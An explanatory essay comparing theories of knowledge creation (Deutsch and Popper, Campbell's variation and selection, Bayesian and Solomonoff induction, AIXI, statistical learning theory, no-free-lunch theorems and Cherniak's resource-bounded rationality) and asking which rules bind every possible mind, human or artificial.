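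In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch proposed a further standard, that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would stop it from accounting for what it is supposed to explain. He contrasts a Greek myth about winter with the scientific explanation. In the myth, winter comes because the goddess of the harvest grieves while her daughter Persephone spends part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in other gods, or replace the grief with anger, and the myth would still account for winter. The scientific explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans away from the Sun for half of the year. This explanation leaves little room for changes, and it also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, which the myth does not.

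The regions of the circle show the difference exactly. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line that it crosses, so the total is

1 + lines + crossings

Six points make 15 pairs, so there are 15 lines. Every set of four points produces one crossing, and six points contain 15 such sets. The total is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. Each term counts something in the drawing, so changing any of them would misdescribe it. The earlier family of rules can also produce 31 if c is set to −1/120, but the only reason to choose that number is that it gives the desired answer. With seven points, the patched rule gives 58, while the true number is 57.

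The standard works well in clear cases and eliminates most of the infinitely many rules that fit the data, but it's much harder to state in a way that any thinker could apply. Hall concedes that nobody can yet define "hard to vary" precisely, partly because nobody can say exactly what an explanation is, though he adds that "we know it when we see it". He guesses that a full definition will come only with the program for a mind that can create explanations. He also repeats Deutsch's maxim that people haven't understood something if they can't program it, which implies that nobody understands the standard yet.

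Sweetlyrational argues that the "hard to vary" standard is circular and depends on the judge. It is circular because to judge whether a changed version of an explanation still explains the facts, one must already know what explaining is. It depends on the judge because "hard to vary" may mean only that a particular person can't think of a good alternative, and someone with more imagination might find one easily.

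Circularity is the less serious complaint. Mathematicians recognised good proofs for two thousand years before anyone wrote down formal rules of proof, so people can apply a standard that they can't yet define. The complaint that the standard depends on who is judging matters more if the standard is supposed to hold for every possible mind. A machine that could generate a million variants of a theory in an afternoon might easily vary a theory that a physicist finds hard to vary. Deutsch could answer that the standard depends on whether good variants exist, even if nobody has thought of them. The standard would then be the same for everybody, but nobody could be sure of having met it.

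Nielson, in *The Theory of Anything*, a podcast that applies Popper's ideas to AI, doubts that even the best theories are very hard to vary. He prefers Popper's older rule that a scientist may repair a theory in trouble only by making it more testable. The rule allows proposing the planet Vulcan, because astronomers could look for it, but not a planet invisible to every instrument. This rule is easier to apply than Deutsch's standard, but it also allows changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity to 2.00000016, which was testable but explained nothing.

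### Are there only two sources of knowledge?

Deutsch disagrees with Campbell about how common knowledge creation is. He holds that only biological evolution and people create knowledge. In a radio interview with KERA (2011), he described other species as "incapable of generating knowledge". Nielson calls this the two-sources hypothesis. Although Nielson has spent years promoting Deutsch's ideas, he devoted a series of episodes in early 2024 to possible counterexamples.

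One was an evolved program that makes a robot walk. Bongard (2013) describes a project by Reil and colleagues, who evolved a simulated two-legged robot to walk, and then to walk towards a sound. Reil told Discover about a humanlike figure whose body plan had 700 parameters to set. A randomly wired network only made it twitch, and the system was too complex to adjust by hand. His team used a genetic algorithm, which varies a population of controllers and breeds from the ones that perform best. The result is adapted information that tends to persist, because the algorithm keeps the controllers that work. By Deutsch's own definition it should therefore be knowledge, but Nielson says Deutsch does not count it.

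The programmers contributed some of the knowledge by deciding what could vary and how to score a walk, but none of them knew the settings that would keep the figure upright. Cziko's chapter *Evolutionary Computing* has a section called "The Computer Can Know More than the Programmer".

The immune system is a harder case for Deutsch. A person can form antibodies to a molecule that no ancestor ever encountered, so the information about its shape cannot have come from inherited genes. Deutsch could call this biological evolution, since genes in the immune cells do mutate and compete. But if evolution can happen inside one body within two weeks, it is hard to see why it can't happen inside a computer. The first of the two sources would then be variation and selection wherever they occur, which is Campbell's theory.

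Nielson's list also includes animal learning. Deutsch maintains that the knowledge in animal behaviour is in the genes, yet he admits that animals have memes, ideas or habits that spread by imitation. In his 2019 essay, he says that apes copy one another with inborn "hacks" that need no understanding and work only for simple behaviour. This may well be correct, but if a young chimpanzee learns from its mother to crack a particular kind of nut with a particular kind of stone, only the ability to copy her is inborn. The technique would be lost if the whole troop died, even if the genes survived in other troops.

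Nielson suggests putting all such cases in a separate class, "simul-knowledge", short for a simulacrum of knowledge. His definition of it is simply Deutsch's definition of knowledge taken at face value, without the unstated extra conditions. That is awkward for Deutsch because it suggests that his definition alone doesn't exclude the robot. In 2025, Nielson and Johansen returned to the dispute in *The Theory of Anything*, asking whether knowledge grows only rarely, as Deutsch seems to think, or at every level of nature.

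The two-sources claim is probably false, but these cases don't refute the narrower claim that people are the only known creators of explanations, because the robot's controller doesn't explain walking and an antibody doesn't explain a virus. Deutsch's thesis about all thinkers concerns only explanatory knowledge, so he can give up the two-sources claim and keep the thesis. He might even welcome the robot, since it shows that variation and selection can produce useful new information on a silicon chip as well as in DNA.

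### Could anything break the rule?

Campbell's theory can look true by definition, because he wrote that gaining knowledge "of necessity" involves searching blindly, and nobody can know in advance what they have yet to find out. Cziko acknowledges this problem and quotes a defender of the theory, who answers that it could have been false. People might have gained knowledge through prayer, or experience might simply have imprinted its patterns on a passive mind, as many philosophers believed it does.

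A locksmith can also push a blank key into a lock, read the marks that the lock leaves on the metal and file the key to match, without trying a series of wrong keys. Copying software onto a second computer likewise makes that computer fit its user's needs better without trial and error. Cziko concludes that Campbell went too far if he meant that every gain in fit comes from selection. Cziko defends the weaker claim that such methods only pass on information that already exists, such as the shape of the lock, and that the methods themselves, such as locksmithing, arose through earlier trial and error.

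Nielson and Elton found a counterexample in statistics that is harder to dismiss. Suppose that weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms stretch a spring by 2, 4 and 7 centimetres, and someone wants the straight line through zero that fits best. One method is to try different slopes. A slope of 3 gives squared errors that add up to 9, a slope of 2.5 brings them down to 1.5 and a slope of 2 to 1, and after more attempts the search settles near 2.2. The other method is to multiply each weight by its stretch, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared weights:

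(1×2 + 2×4 + 3×7) ÷ (1² + 2² + 3²) = 31 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.21

The formula gives the best slope in one calculation, without trying and rejecting candidates, yet whoever uses it learns something about the spring. A Popperian can answer that the real conjecture was the straight line, which someone had to propose before the formula could be used. That is a good answer to the claim that the knowledge came from the data alone, but a Popperian who gives it concedes that part of the learning happened without trial and error.

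Supporters of variation and selection disagree about whether it covers even a well-understood algorithm that seems to fit it, so the boundary of the idea is unclear. Nielson and Elton removed the word "blind" from Campbell's theory and restated it as a loop: start with a problem, propose solutions, measure how good they are, tend to keep the better ones, and repeat. They count the usual way of training a neural network, which adjusts its connections step by step to reduce its errors, as an instance of this loop. Cziko, who also supports the theory, classes that procedure as instruction and counts it as selection only when someone restarts it from new random settings.

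Nielson and Elton offered the naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method often used in spam filters, as a procedure that doesn't follow the pattern of conjecture and criticism. Vmasrani showed that it easily fits the pattern. The filter calculates scores for "spam" and "not spam" and keeps the higher one, so one could say that it proposes two solutions and eliminates the worse. On that reading, a program that finds the largest number in a list also works by conjecture and criticism. Nielson replied that he had been looking for refutations of Campbell's theory, not endorsing it. Elton agreed that the framework was still too "meta" to yield anything interesting.

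Whether anything could break the rule therefore depends on how much "conjecture and criticism" means.

| What the rule requires | What would break it | Is there such a case? |
|---|---|---|
| The theory goes beyond what the observations entail | Deducing a general law from finitely many observations | No, and logic rules it out |
| The thinker tries candidates and drops the worse ones | Reaching the answer in one calculation | Yes, fitting a line by formula |
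| The thinker proposes candidates without knowing which are likely to work | An expert's informed guess | Yes, every day |
| Any knowledge that guides the guesses came from earlier blind trials | Guiding knowledge with some other origin | None is known |

Psychologists have mostly argued about the third row. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, says that after more than fifty years they had not settled whether Campbell was right, perhaps because neither side had defined blindness. He proposes describing an idea by how likely the thinker was to come up with it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about its usefulness. This makes blindness a matter of degree, which seems sensible. A chess master choosing a move knows more about where to look than the PIN thief does, but less than someone following a recipe.

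The fourth row shows how Campbell's defenders account for experts. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* postulates that whatever makes a guess better than blind must itself come from earlier blind trials. This may be true of all life on Earth, but it is a claim about ancestry and doesn't settle how any particular thinker works now. An artificial mind could start with everything people have learned by trial and error and continue by some other method, and the postulate would still hold.

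### What the logic alone requires

Only the constraint in the first row of the table holds for every possible thinker. No mind, whatever its material or design, can get a general theory out of observations without adding something of its own. Machine learning researchers separately reached much the same conclusion. According to *Explore every episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything*, Nielson thinks Popper's refutation of induction is the same argument that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell makes about the "futility of bias free learning". Mitchell imagines a program that must sort cases into two classes and assumes nothing about them beyond its examples. For any new case, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples put it in one class and half in the other, so the program can classify only the cases it has already seen.

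The constraint comes with a weak norm. A person or machine that accepts both a theory and a report that contradicts it has made a mistake somewhere. But this norm would not have helped astronomers decide when they had to choose between a new planet and a new theory of gravity.

Popper's argument can't show that all thinkers must arrive at new ideas in the same way, because he held that there is no logical method of having them and left the question of how they arise to psychology. A program could write down every possible formula in order of length, check each against the data and delete those that fail. It would satisfy Popper's requirements, since it guesses and eliminates errors, but Einstein did not find general relativity like that. If the program and Einstein both count as working in "fundamentally the same way", we learn very little from the phrase about how an artificial mind would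 think.

Deutsch thinks such a program would not get far, because the space of possible ideas is much too large to search exhaustively and the searcher also has to keep revising what it is looking for. So it is plausible that any successful thinker needs a better method than going through a list, and perhaps something like human creativity. But this argument concerns what a thinker can do with limited time and memory, and it doesn't follow from Popper's logic. It would also have to show that no efficient search is very different from the human one, which nobody has done.

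The logic also doesn't determine which of the surviving theories to rely on. After five points on the circle, the doubling rule and infinitely many rivals all fit the results, so anyone who has to predict the sixth needs a reason to prefer one rule. Deutsch would look for an explanation that is hard to vary, while a Bayesian would compare the rules' probabilities.

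## Do Bayesian and statistical theories of learning bind every mind?

Bayesians hold that a thinker should give every hypothesis a credence, which is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, and revise it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Popper and Deutsch reject this account of science, but the Bayesian rule doesn't mention neurons or silicon any more than theirs does. It uses a theorem named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes:

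P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence in hypothesis H before the evidence E arrives. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. P(H | E) is the new credence in H, after the evidence arrives.

Suppose someone counting regions in a circle gives a credence of 0.9 to the doubling rule and 0.1 to the rule that adds 1, the lines and the crossings. Both rules predicted the first five counts with certainty, so the theorem leaves the credences at 0.9 and 0.1. With six points the count is 31. The doubling rule gave that result no chance, so its credence falls to 0 and the other rule's rises to

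(1 × 0.1) ÷ (0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 1

Only the prior separated the two rules until the sixth point, when the evidence was enough to tell them apart. A credence of 1 is also too high, because it leaves no probability for the rules this person never thought of.

### Credences that lose money

The best-known argument that credences must obey the rules of probability is about bets. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) traces it to work by Bruno de Finetti in 1937. A robot might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. The robot would then consider 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. Suppose a bookmaker sells it both tickets for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the robot is certain to lose 0.20. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. If the two credences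 added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could also guarantee a profit by buying the tickets from the robot.

A similar argument needs no money. Score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If it rains, the robot's score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

and it is the same if the day is dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 in either case. The robot could therefore have been closer to the truth without knowing anything more about the weather.

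Both arguments apply to people and robots alike, but they only restrict how credences fit together. A thinker who is 99 per cent sure that the Moon is made of cheese, and 1 per cent sure that it isn't, has coherent credences, so a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from them. Coherence also isn't a condition that every knowledge-producing process must satisfy, since people have produced a great deal of science even though their credences are often incoherent. The rules of probability are a norm, at least for thinkers who have credences and act on them.

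In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) similarly says that, on the usual Bayesian view, rationality requires coherent credences and revision by Bayes' theorem but leaves the prior open. Some Bayesians require less. Sterkenburg notes that the philosopher Colin Howson, for example, didn't regard the revision rule as a core principle.

### A prior over every computer program

In 1964 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was supposed to suit every problem. Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s, and count every computer program that could have printed it as a hypothesis. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program weighs 1/1,024 and an 11-bit program half as much. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

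M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over every such program p

The learner predicts the next digit by comparing the total for x followed by 1 with the total for x followed by 0. This favours simple patterns. A short program can print a million zeros, whereas a program that prints a million patternless digits has to contain more or less all of them.

How long a program is depends on the machine that runs it. The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U print x. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter:

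K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Here c depends on the two machines, U and V, and not on x. The proof uses emulation. As *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, a universal machine can run any other machine's programs if a fixed string of code, the translator, comes first. U will therefore print x when given the translator for V followed by V's shortest program for x. If the translator is 10,000 bits long, U's shortest program for any string is at most 10,000 bits longer than V's.

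This is the closest thing in mathematics to Deutsch's claim that designs make no fundamental difference. It also carries over to prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that when Solomonoff's learner predicts a sequence generated by a program, it makes no more mistakes than a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Switching machines therefore changes that limit only by a constant, however long the sequence is.

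The constant can be arbitrarily large, though. Sterkenburg explains that if two machines are fixed first, the difference per digit shrinks towards zero as the string grows, but if the string is fixed first, one can find two machines whose measures of its complexity differ by any amount. Neth gives the example of a string of ten zeros. On an ordinary machine, the simplest continuation is more zeros, but on a peculiar enough machine, "ten zeros and then ones" is the simpler pattern, and a learner based on that machine will predict a one.

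### What a constant costs

A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time shows what such a constant means in practice. Suppose a learner is deciding between this hypothesis and the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. In bits, which are powers of two, a head adds 0.485 and a tail subtracts 0.737. If the coin really is biased, the average gain per toss is

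0.7 × 0.485 − 0.3 × 0.737 ≈ 0.12 bits

Suppose the learner's design gives the biased coin 20 bits less prior weight than the fair one, which is odds of about a million to one against. The evidence will take about 20 ÷ 0.1187 ≈ 170 tosses to cancel the prior. The table also includes a gap of 1,000 bits and a coin whose bias is much harder to detect.

| Prior gap | Tosses to cancel it if 70% land heads | Tosses to cancel it if 51% land heads |
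|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 170 | about 69,000 |
| 1,000 bits | about 8,400 | about 3.5 million |

A learner that began by giving both hypotheses equal probability would have a clear answer within a hundred tosses of the 70 per cent coin. A learner that began with a gap of 1,000 bits in favour of the wrong hypothesis still strongly favours it after 5,000 tosses.

Sterkenburg proves a general limit on these gaps. Each prediction carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm (base 2) of the probability the learner gave to what actually happened. The total penalty of a Bayesian with many hypotheses exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most minus the logarithm (base 2) of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the best hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^−1000, the difference is therefore at most 1,000 bits, even over an infinite future. But if it starts with a weight of zero, there is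 no such limit, and no amount of evidence can raise that weight.

Every learner that a computer can run has blind spots of this kind. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to find one by building a sequence of digits from the learner's own predictions. At each step, the learner outputs a probability that the next digit is 1. The next digit is 1 if that probability is below a half and 0 otherwise, and it is given to the learner before the next prediction. The learner never does better than guessing on this sequence, though another program could predict every digit by running the learner and doing the opposite. Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem only because no computer can run it.

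Neth uses this to question whether different minds will end up agreeing. Two ideal Solomonoff learners based on different machines will almost certainly converge as the data accumulate. Real minds could at best be computable approximations of that ideal. If two approximations have different blind spots, they are not guaranteed to converge, and some shared evidence could even drive them further apart. The theorem about constants therefore applies to learners that can't exist, at least if brains and computers are limited to what a Turing machine can do.

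### When the learner also has to act

Solomonoff's learner only observes, but in 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that also acts. AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. It then takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI either. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, regard it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence. They acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice.

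Leike and Hutter showed how much harm a bad choice of prior can do. They gave AIXI a "dogmatic prior", which assigns most of its probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular routine, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. They call this punishment "hell".

Suppose that the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. The routine gets only every third digit right, so it earns 1/3 on average, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the agent's confidence in the hell environment is 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobedience means hell. The most it can expect from disobeying is therefore

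0.01 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.0099

which is far less than 1/3, so it obeys. And as long as it obeys, everything it sees is exactly what it would have seen if there were no hell. Bayes' theorem then leaves its fear unchanged forever, and the ideal agent does worse than a coin.

The bad machine differs very little from a good one. Leike and Hutter calculate that a translator of at most 7 bits lets the dogmatic machine run the ordinary machine's programs. A learner that only predicts can make up for 7 bits with about 60 tosses of the 70 per cent coin. But the same 7 bits can ruin an agent, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

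The agent is trapped in its routine much as Deutsch's prehistoric cultures were trapped in their ideas. This supports his and Popper's view that a thinker has to look for errors, because waiting for evidence may not be enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends a similar remedy for the agent, which is to add exploration. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true.

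But exploration has its own dangers. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that eventually does well on average in any computable environment, whichever machine it is based on. To do this, it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also enter a trap it can't escape, and then count as successful because it does as well as any agent could there. If the threat of hell were true, the dogmatic agent would be the sensible one, so no policy on how much to explore is right for every world.

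### How many examples are enough?

Statistical learning theory does without credences in theories. Instead, it asks how many examples a learner needs before a rule that has made no mistakes so far will probably make few in future. Suppose that a learner sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and has a finite list H of possible rules, one of which is always correct. It looks at m examples and keeps any rule that classified all of them correctly. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule will be wrong about at most a fraction ε of new mushrooms if

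m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

where |H| is the number of rules on the list and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof starts with a rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. Its chance of getting all m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m examples right is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

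With 2²⁰ rules (about a million), an error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent risk of failure, the number of examples is

(13.86 + 4.61) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 370

The number of examples needed grows slowly as the list of rules gets longer. Squaring the number of rules, to about a trillion, adds only 277 examples. Even a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules needs only about 14,000.

Popperians should like this procedure. The learner starts with guesses and eliminates the ones that fail, and the theorem gives the chance that the whole procedure will keep a bad rule, without assigning a probability to any individual rule. The theorem holds whether the learner is a botanist or a chip, and in whatever order it tries the rules.

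The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, not a minimum that every mind must meet. A lucky learner, or one with a shorter list, may manage with far fewer. The formula also assumes that the new mushrooms come from the same source as the old ones and that the correct rule is on the list, and the examples can't guarantee either. Other versions of the theorem drop the second assumption, but guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule on its list. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes more generally that a learning method can be justified relative to a set of hypotheses, but that no set of hypotheses has an absolute justification.

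### No learner suits every world

In the 1990s the physicist David Wolpert and the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer proved results, called the no-free-lunch theorems, that seem to show that all learners are equally good. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example in which someone predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of previous mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways to predict from the record. Across the eight histories, all 128 get the same set of scores.

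| Wrong predictions out of three | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

So if all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average. Someone who expects tomorrow's oatmeal to be like today's does no better than someone who always expects a change. The same holds for more realistic problems if we weight them all equally and count only cases the learner hasn't seen.

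Wolpert's result doesn't show that all learners are equally good, because it treats every history as equally likely. That amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. If breakfasts were like that, nobody could learn anything about them, so all methods would do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption. They defend the weaker claim that any method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. This claim doesn't need the assumption, and Putnam's contrary sequence is an example of such a situation.

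The actual world looks more orderly than a random draw from all possible worlds. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits, because there aren't enough short programs. By contrast, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that real datasets are highly compressible and that modern neural networks are biased toward simple patterns. Even in networks designed for images, this bias helps with tables of unrelated data. This suggests that one fairly general bias can help a learner across many subjects in our world.

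It doesn't follow that every successful mind must have the same bias. Sterkenburg points out that any predictor favours simplicity under some measure of simplicity, so "prefer simple theories" is empty advice until someone specifies the measure. The data show that some measures suit our world, but not that every mind would have to adopt the same one.

### Do probabilities measure knowledge?

Deutsch thinks the whole Bayesian account misunderstands what science is for. In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, he considers the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. Suppose science tries to maximise some quantity, and this theory has an amount q of it. The theory's negation, that fusion does not power the Sun, explains nothing, so it should have none of that quantity. But if q were a probability, the negation would have 1 − q. He adds that quantum theory and general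 relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, even though together they contain most of what physicists understand about the universe.

Bayesians have a good answer to part of this. The probability 1 − q is the combined share of all the rival explanations, including those nobody has thought of, and doesn't belong to a single explanation called "not fusion". A physicist can also be almost certain that quantum theory and relativity are each very nearly right in the conditions where people have tested them, even though they can't both be exactly right.

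Deutsch does refute the idea that scientists should seek the most probable theories. Somebody will almost certainly sneeze tomorrow, but no one would trade general relativity for that knowledge. However, a Bayesian need not judge a theory's worth by its probability. The requirement that credences be coherent could govern how confident to be, while some other standard determines which theories are worth having.

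Deutsch's complaint about creativity is harder to answer. Bayes' theorem redistributes credence among hypotheses already on the list, so it would never have added curved space to the explanations for Mercury's orbit. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem by listing every program from the start, but a program that prints correct predictions may be as hard to understand as the world itself. In 1997 Deutsch imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment. It could predict that a spaceship would explode, but not explain why or how to fix it. Engineers could submit millions of designs until one survived, and they would then have a working spaceship that they barely understood. Deutsch defines thinking as the creation of explanations, so by his definition perfect prediction alone is not thinking.

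The dispute about ranking theories is closer. Deutsch (2015), in *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, describes a scientific method that doesn't use credences. In this method, an explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts in question, seems to conflict with other good explanations, or is easy to vary. An experiment can make a theory problematic, but only a good rival explanation can refute it. For example, when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, no one had a good explanation involving new physics, and the good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

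A Bayesian would reach the same verdict with numbers. Suppose that such experiments have a one in a thousand chance of a serious equipment fault, and that relativity has a one in a million chance of failing in this way. If either would have produced the surprising result, the odds are a thousand to one in favour of a fault. Deutsch could fairly ask where these figures came from. Presumably they would come from what physicists know about cables, clocks and the many successes of relativity, so the verdict would rest mostly on explanations, and the numbers would summarise it. Still, the numbers could help someone decide how much money to spend on checking the cable before announcing that relativity has failed.

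Deutsch also argues that although infinitely many formulas fit any set of data, scientists are lucky to have even two good explanations of the same thing. If he is right, they seldom need a prior to choose between explanations. This describes fundamental physics reasonably well, but it fits medicine less well, because doctors often have several good explanations of a patient's symptoms and have to treat the patient before they can rule any of them out.

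Deutsch's own method also leaves room for disagreement. He accepts that people who apply it may differ about what counts as a problem or even as an explanation, because someone can always invent a new kind of explanation, as Darwin did. Two minds could therefore follow Deutsch's method and still prefer different theories, just as two Bayesians with different priors can.

### Shared rules and free choices

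Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a common description of these theories, in which many learning methods take two inputs, the data and a set of assumptions. A Bayesian's assumptions are the prior, and the mushroom classifier's are its list of rules. The method can be the same for every learner, and mathematicians can prove that it works well relative to the assumptions, but it produces nothing until someone or something supplies those assumptions.

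| Part of the theory | Status |
|---|---|
| The learner must assume something beyond its data | Constraint on every mind |
| No learner can detect every computable pattern | Constraint on every mind that a computer could emulate |
| Credences must fit together | Norm for any thinker that acts on credences |
| Revise credences by Bayes' theorem | Norm that most Bayesians accept and Popperians reject |
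| The prior, the universal machine or the list of hypotheses | Choice of design |
| How much to explore | Choice of design |

None of the entries depends on the material a mind is made of, so the mathematics supports substrate independence in the strict sense. It gives much less support to Deutsch's stronger claim about all designs. Logic doesn't settle the choices in the last two rows, but a mind whose assumptions suit its world badly may learn very little there. Still, more than one set of assumptions can suit the same world. For example, two minds that predict eclipses perfectly could still disagree about a question on which they have ten bits of evidence, if their priors differ by a factor of a thousand.

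## Can a different design or more resources change the rules?

Deutsch grants that thinkers may differ in speed and memory, but he treats the difference as minor because technology can remove it. Speed and memory affect how soon a thinker finishes a task. If they also affect what a thinker ought to do, a person and a much faster machine could each be right to follow rules that would be wrong for the other.

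Consistency is a good test case because it looks like a norm that no amount of speed or memory could alter, yet a thinker needs both to find the contradictions it wants to avoid.

### The cost of being consistent

Someone waiting for Ana believes three things: her train is late; if her train is late, she took the bus; and she didn't take the bus. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, but all three can't. A truth table shows this by listing every combination of truth values for the two simple statements.

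| Train late? | Ana took the bus? | Which beliefs are true |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | first and second |
| yes | no | first and third |
| no | yes | second |
| no | no | second and third |

(By convention, the second belief counts as true whenever the train is on time.)

In *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Cherniak (1981) argued that philosophers routinely assume a perfectly logical thinker who could not exist. A truth table for two simple statements has four lines, and each further statement doubles the number. One of Cherniak's examples involves only 138 logically independent statements, far fewer than any adult has opinions about. Their truth table has 2¹³⁸ lines, about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ lines a second would need about 10¹⁶ years to finish, roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe.

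Faster hardware hardly helps. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more statements in the same time, because each added statement doubles the work and 2²⁰ is about a million.

A better method helps much more. The psychologists Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto hold that people imagine one possibility that fits the first few statements and check whether it fits the rest, instead of going through all the cases. This is easy when the first possibility works and hard when they have to look for another. Computer programs also skip most of the truth table, and they often handle problems with many thousands of statements. So Cherniak's figure shows only that truth tables are a hopeless method, which isn't enough to support his conclusion.

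Complexity theory, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size, supplies a stronger argument. A method that needed n³ steps for n statements would take only 2.6 million steps for 138 statements. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of n, like n³. NP is the class of problems for which a method can check a proposed solution that quickly. Consistency belongs to NP, because anyone given the right line of the table can quickly confirm that it makes every belief true. It is also among the hardest problems in NP. If the two classes differ, every method for testing consistency will be too slow in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls the claim that they differ a conjecture, which many regard as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

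A quantum computer could search the table in roughly the square root of the number of steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, it would finish 138 statements in under ten minutes, but with 276 statements it would again need 10¹⁶ years. So a machine that uses different physics can handle many more statements, but the number is still limited.

These results concern the hardest cases, which a mind with simple beliefs might never meet, but a mind that did mathematics or science could not count on avoiding them. Cherniak points out that a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the universe runs down, would still be finite. He adds that it would be irrational for a creature even to try for perfect consistency, because the effort would leave no time for anything else, including what it must do to stay alive.

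### Duties that depend on ability

*Reason and Rationality*, by the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Faucher, sets out the usual argument for making norms relative to resources. The argument starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Apes, people and an all-knowing god have very different abilities, so they may have different duties as reasoners.

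On this argument, all thinkers might still share the goal of gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and good reasoning might be whatever achieves this efficiently. But a procedure that is efficient for one kind of thinker may be useless to another, or to the same thinker in a different environment. Samuels and his colleagues conclude that even if the goal is universal, the rules of good reasoning are not.

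This argument moves too quickly from duties to standards. A child who hasn't learned long division isn't to blame for getting 391 ÷ 17 wrong, but the answer is still 23. Similarly, a person with an undetected contradiction among a million beliefs may have done nothing wrong, but at least one of those beliefs is still false. Resources affect how much work a thinker has to do to meet the standard for the result, but not the standard itself.

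Limited resources can't excuse every failure of logic, either. Cherniak left it to psychology to determine which inferences a creature finds easy, and his view allows for creatures that can do advanced logic but can't infer "A" from "A and B". Evnine (2001) replies in *The Universality of Logic* that every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. For instance, any creature that can grasp a theory must be able to join claims with "and" and separate them again.

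Above that minimum, resources affect what a thinker should do. Cherniak proposes that a rational thinker should draw a conclusion only if it follows, is feasible to draw, and looks useful. Endless trivial conclusions follow from "it is raining", such as "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese". The philosopher Gilbert Harman advised that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) argues against this influential principle. At least as practical advice, Harman's principle suits a mind with little room to spare much better than one with plenty.

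More memory can also create duties. A doctor may reasonably remember that a drug is safe in pregnancy but forget which of several hundred papers said so. If one of those papers later turns out to be fraudulent, she can't tell whether her belief depended on it, so she may reasonably go on trusting her general knowledge until she can look the matter up. A machine that could store every paper, and record which conclusions rested on which papers, ought to have done so. It ought then to withdraw any conclusion that rested on the fraudulent paper, unless it can find other support.

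### How a memory is organised

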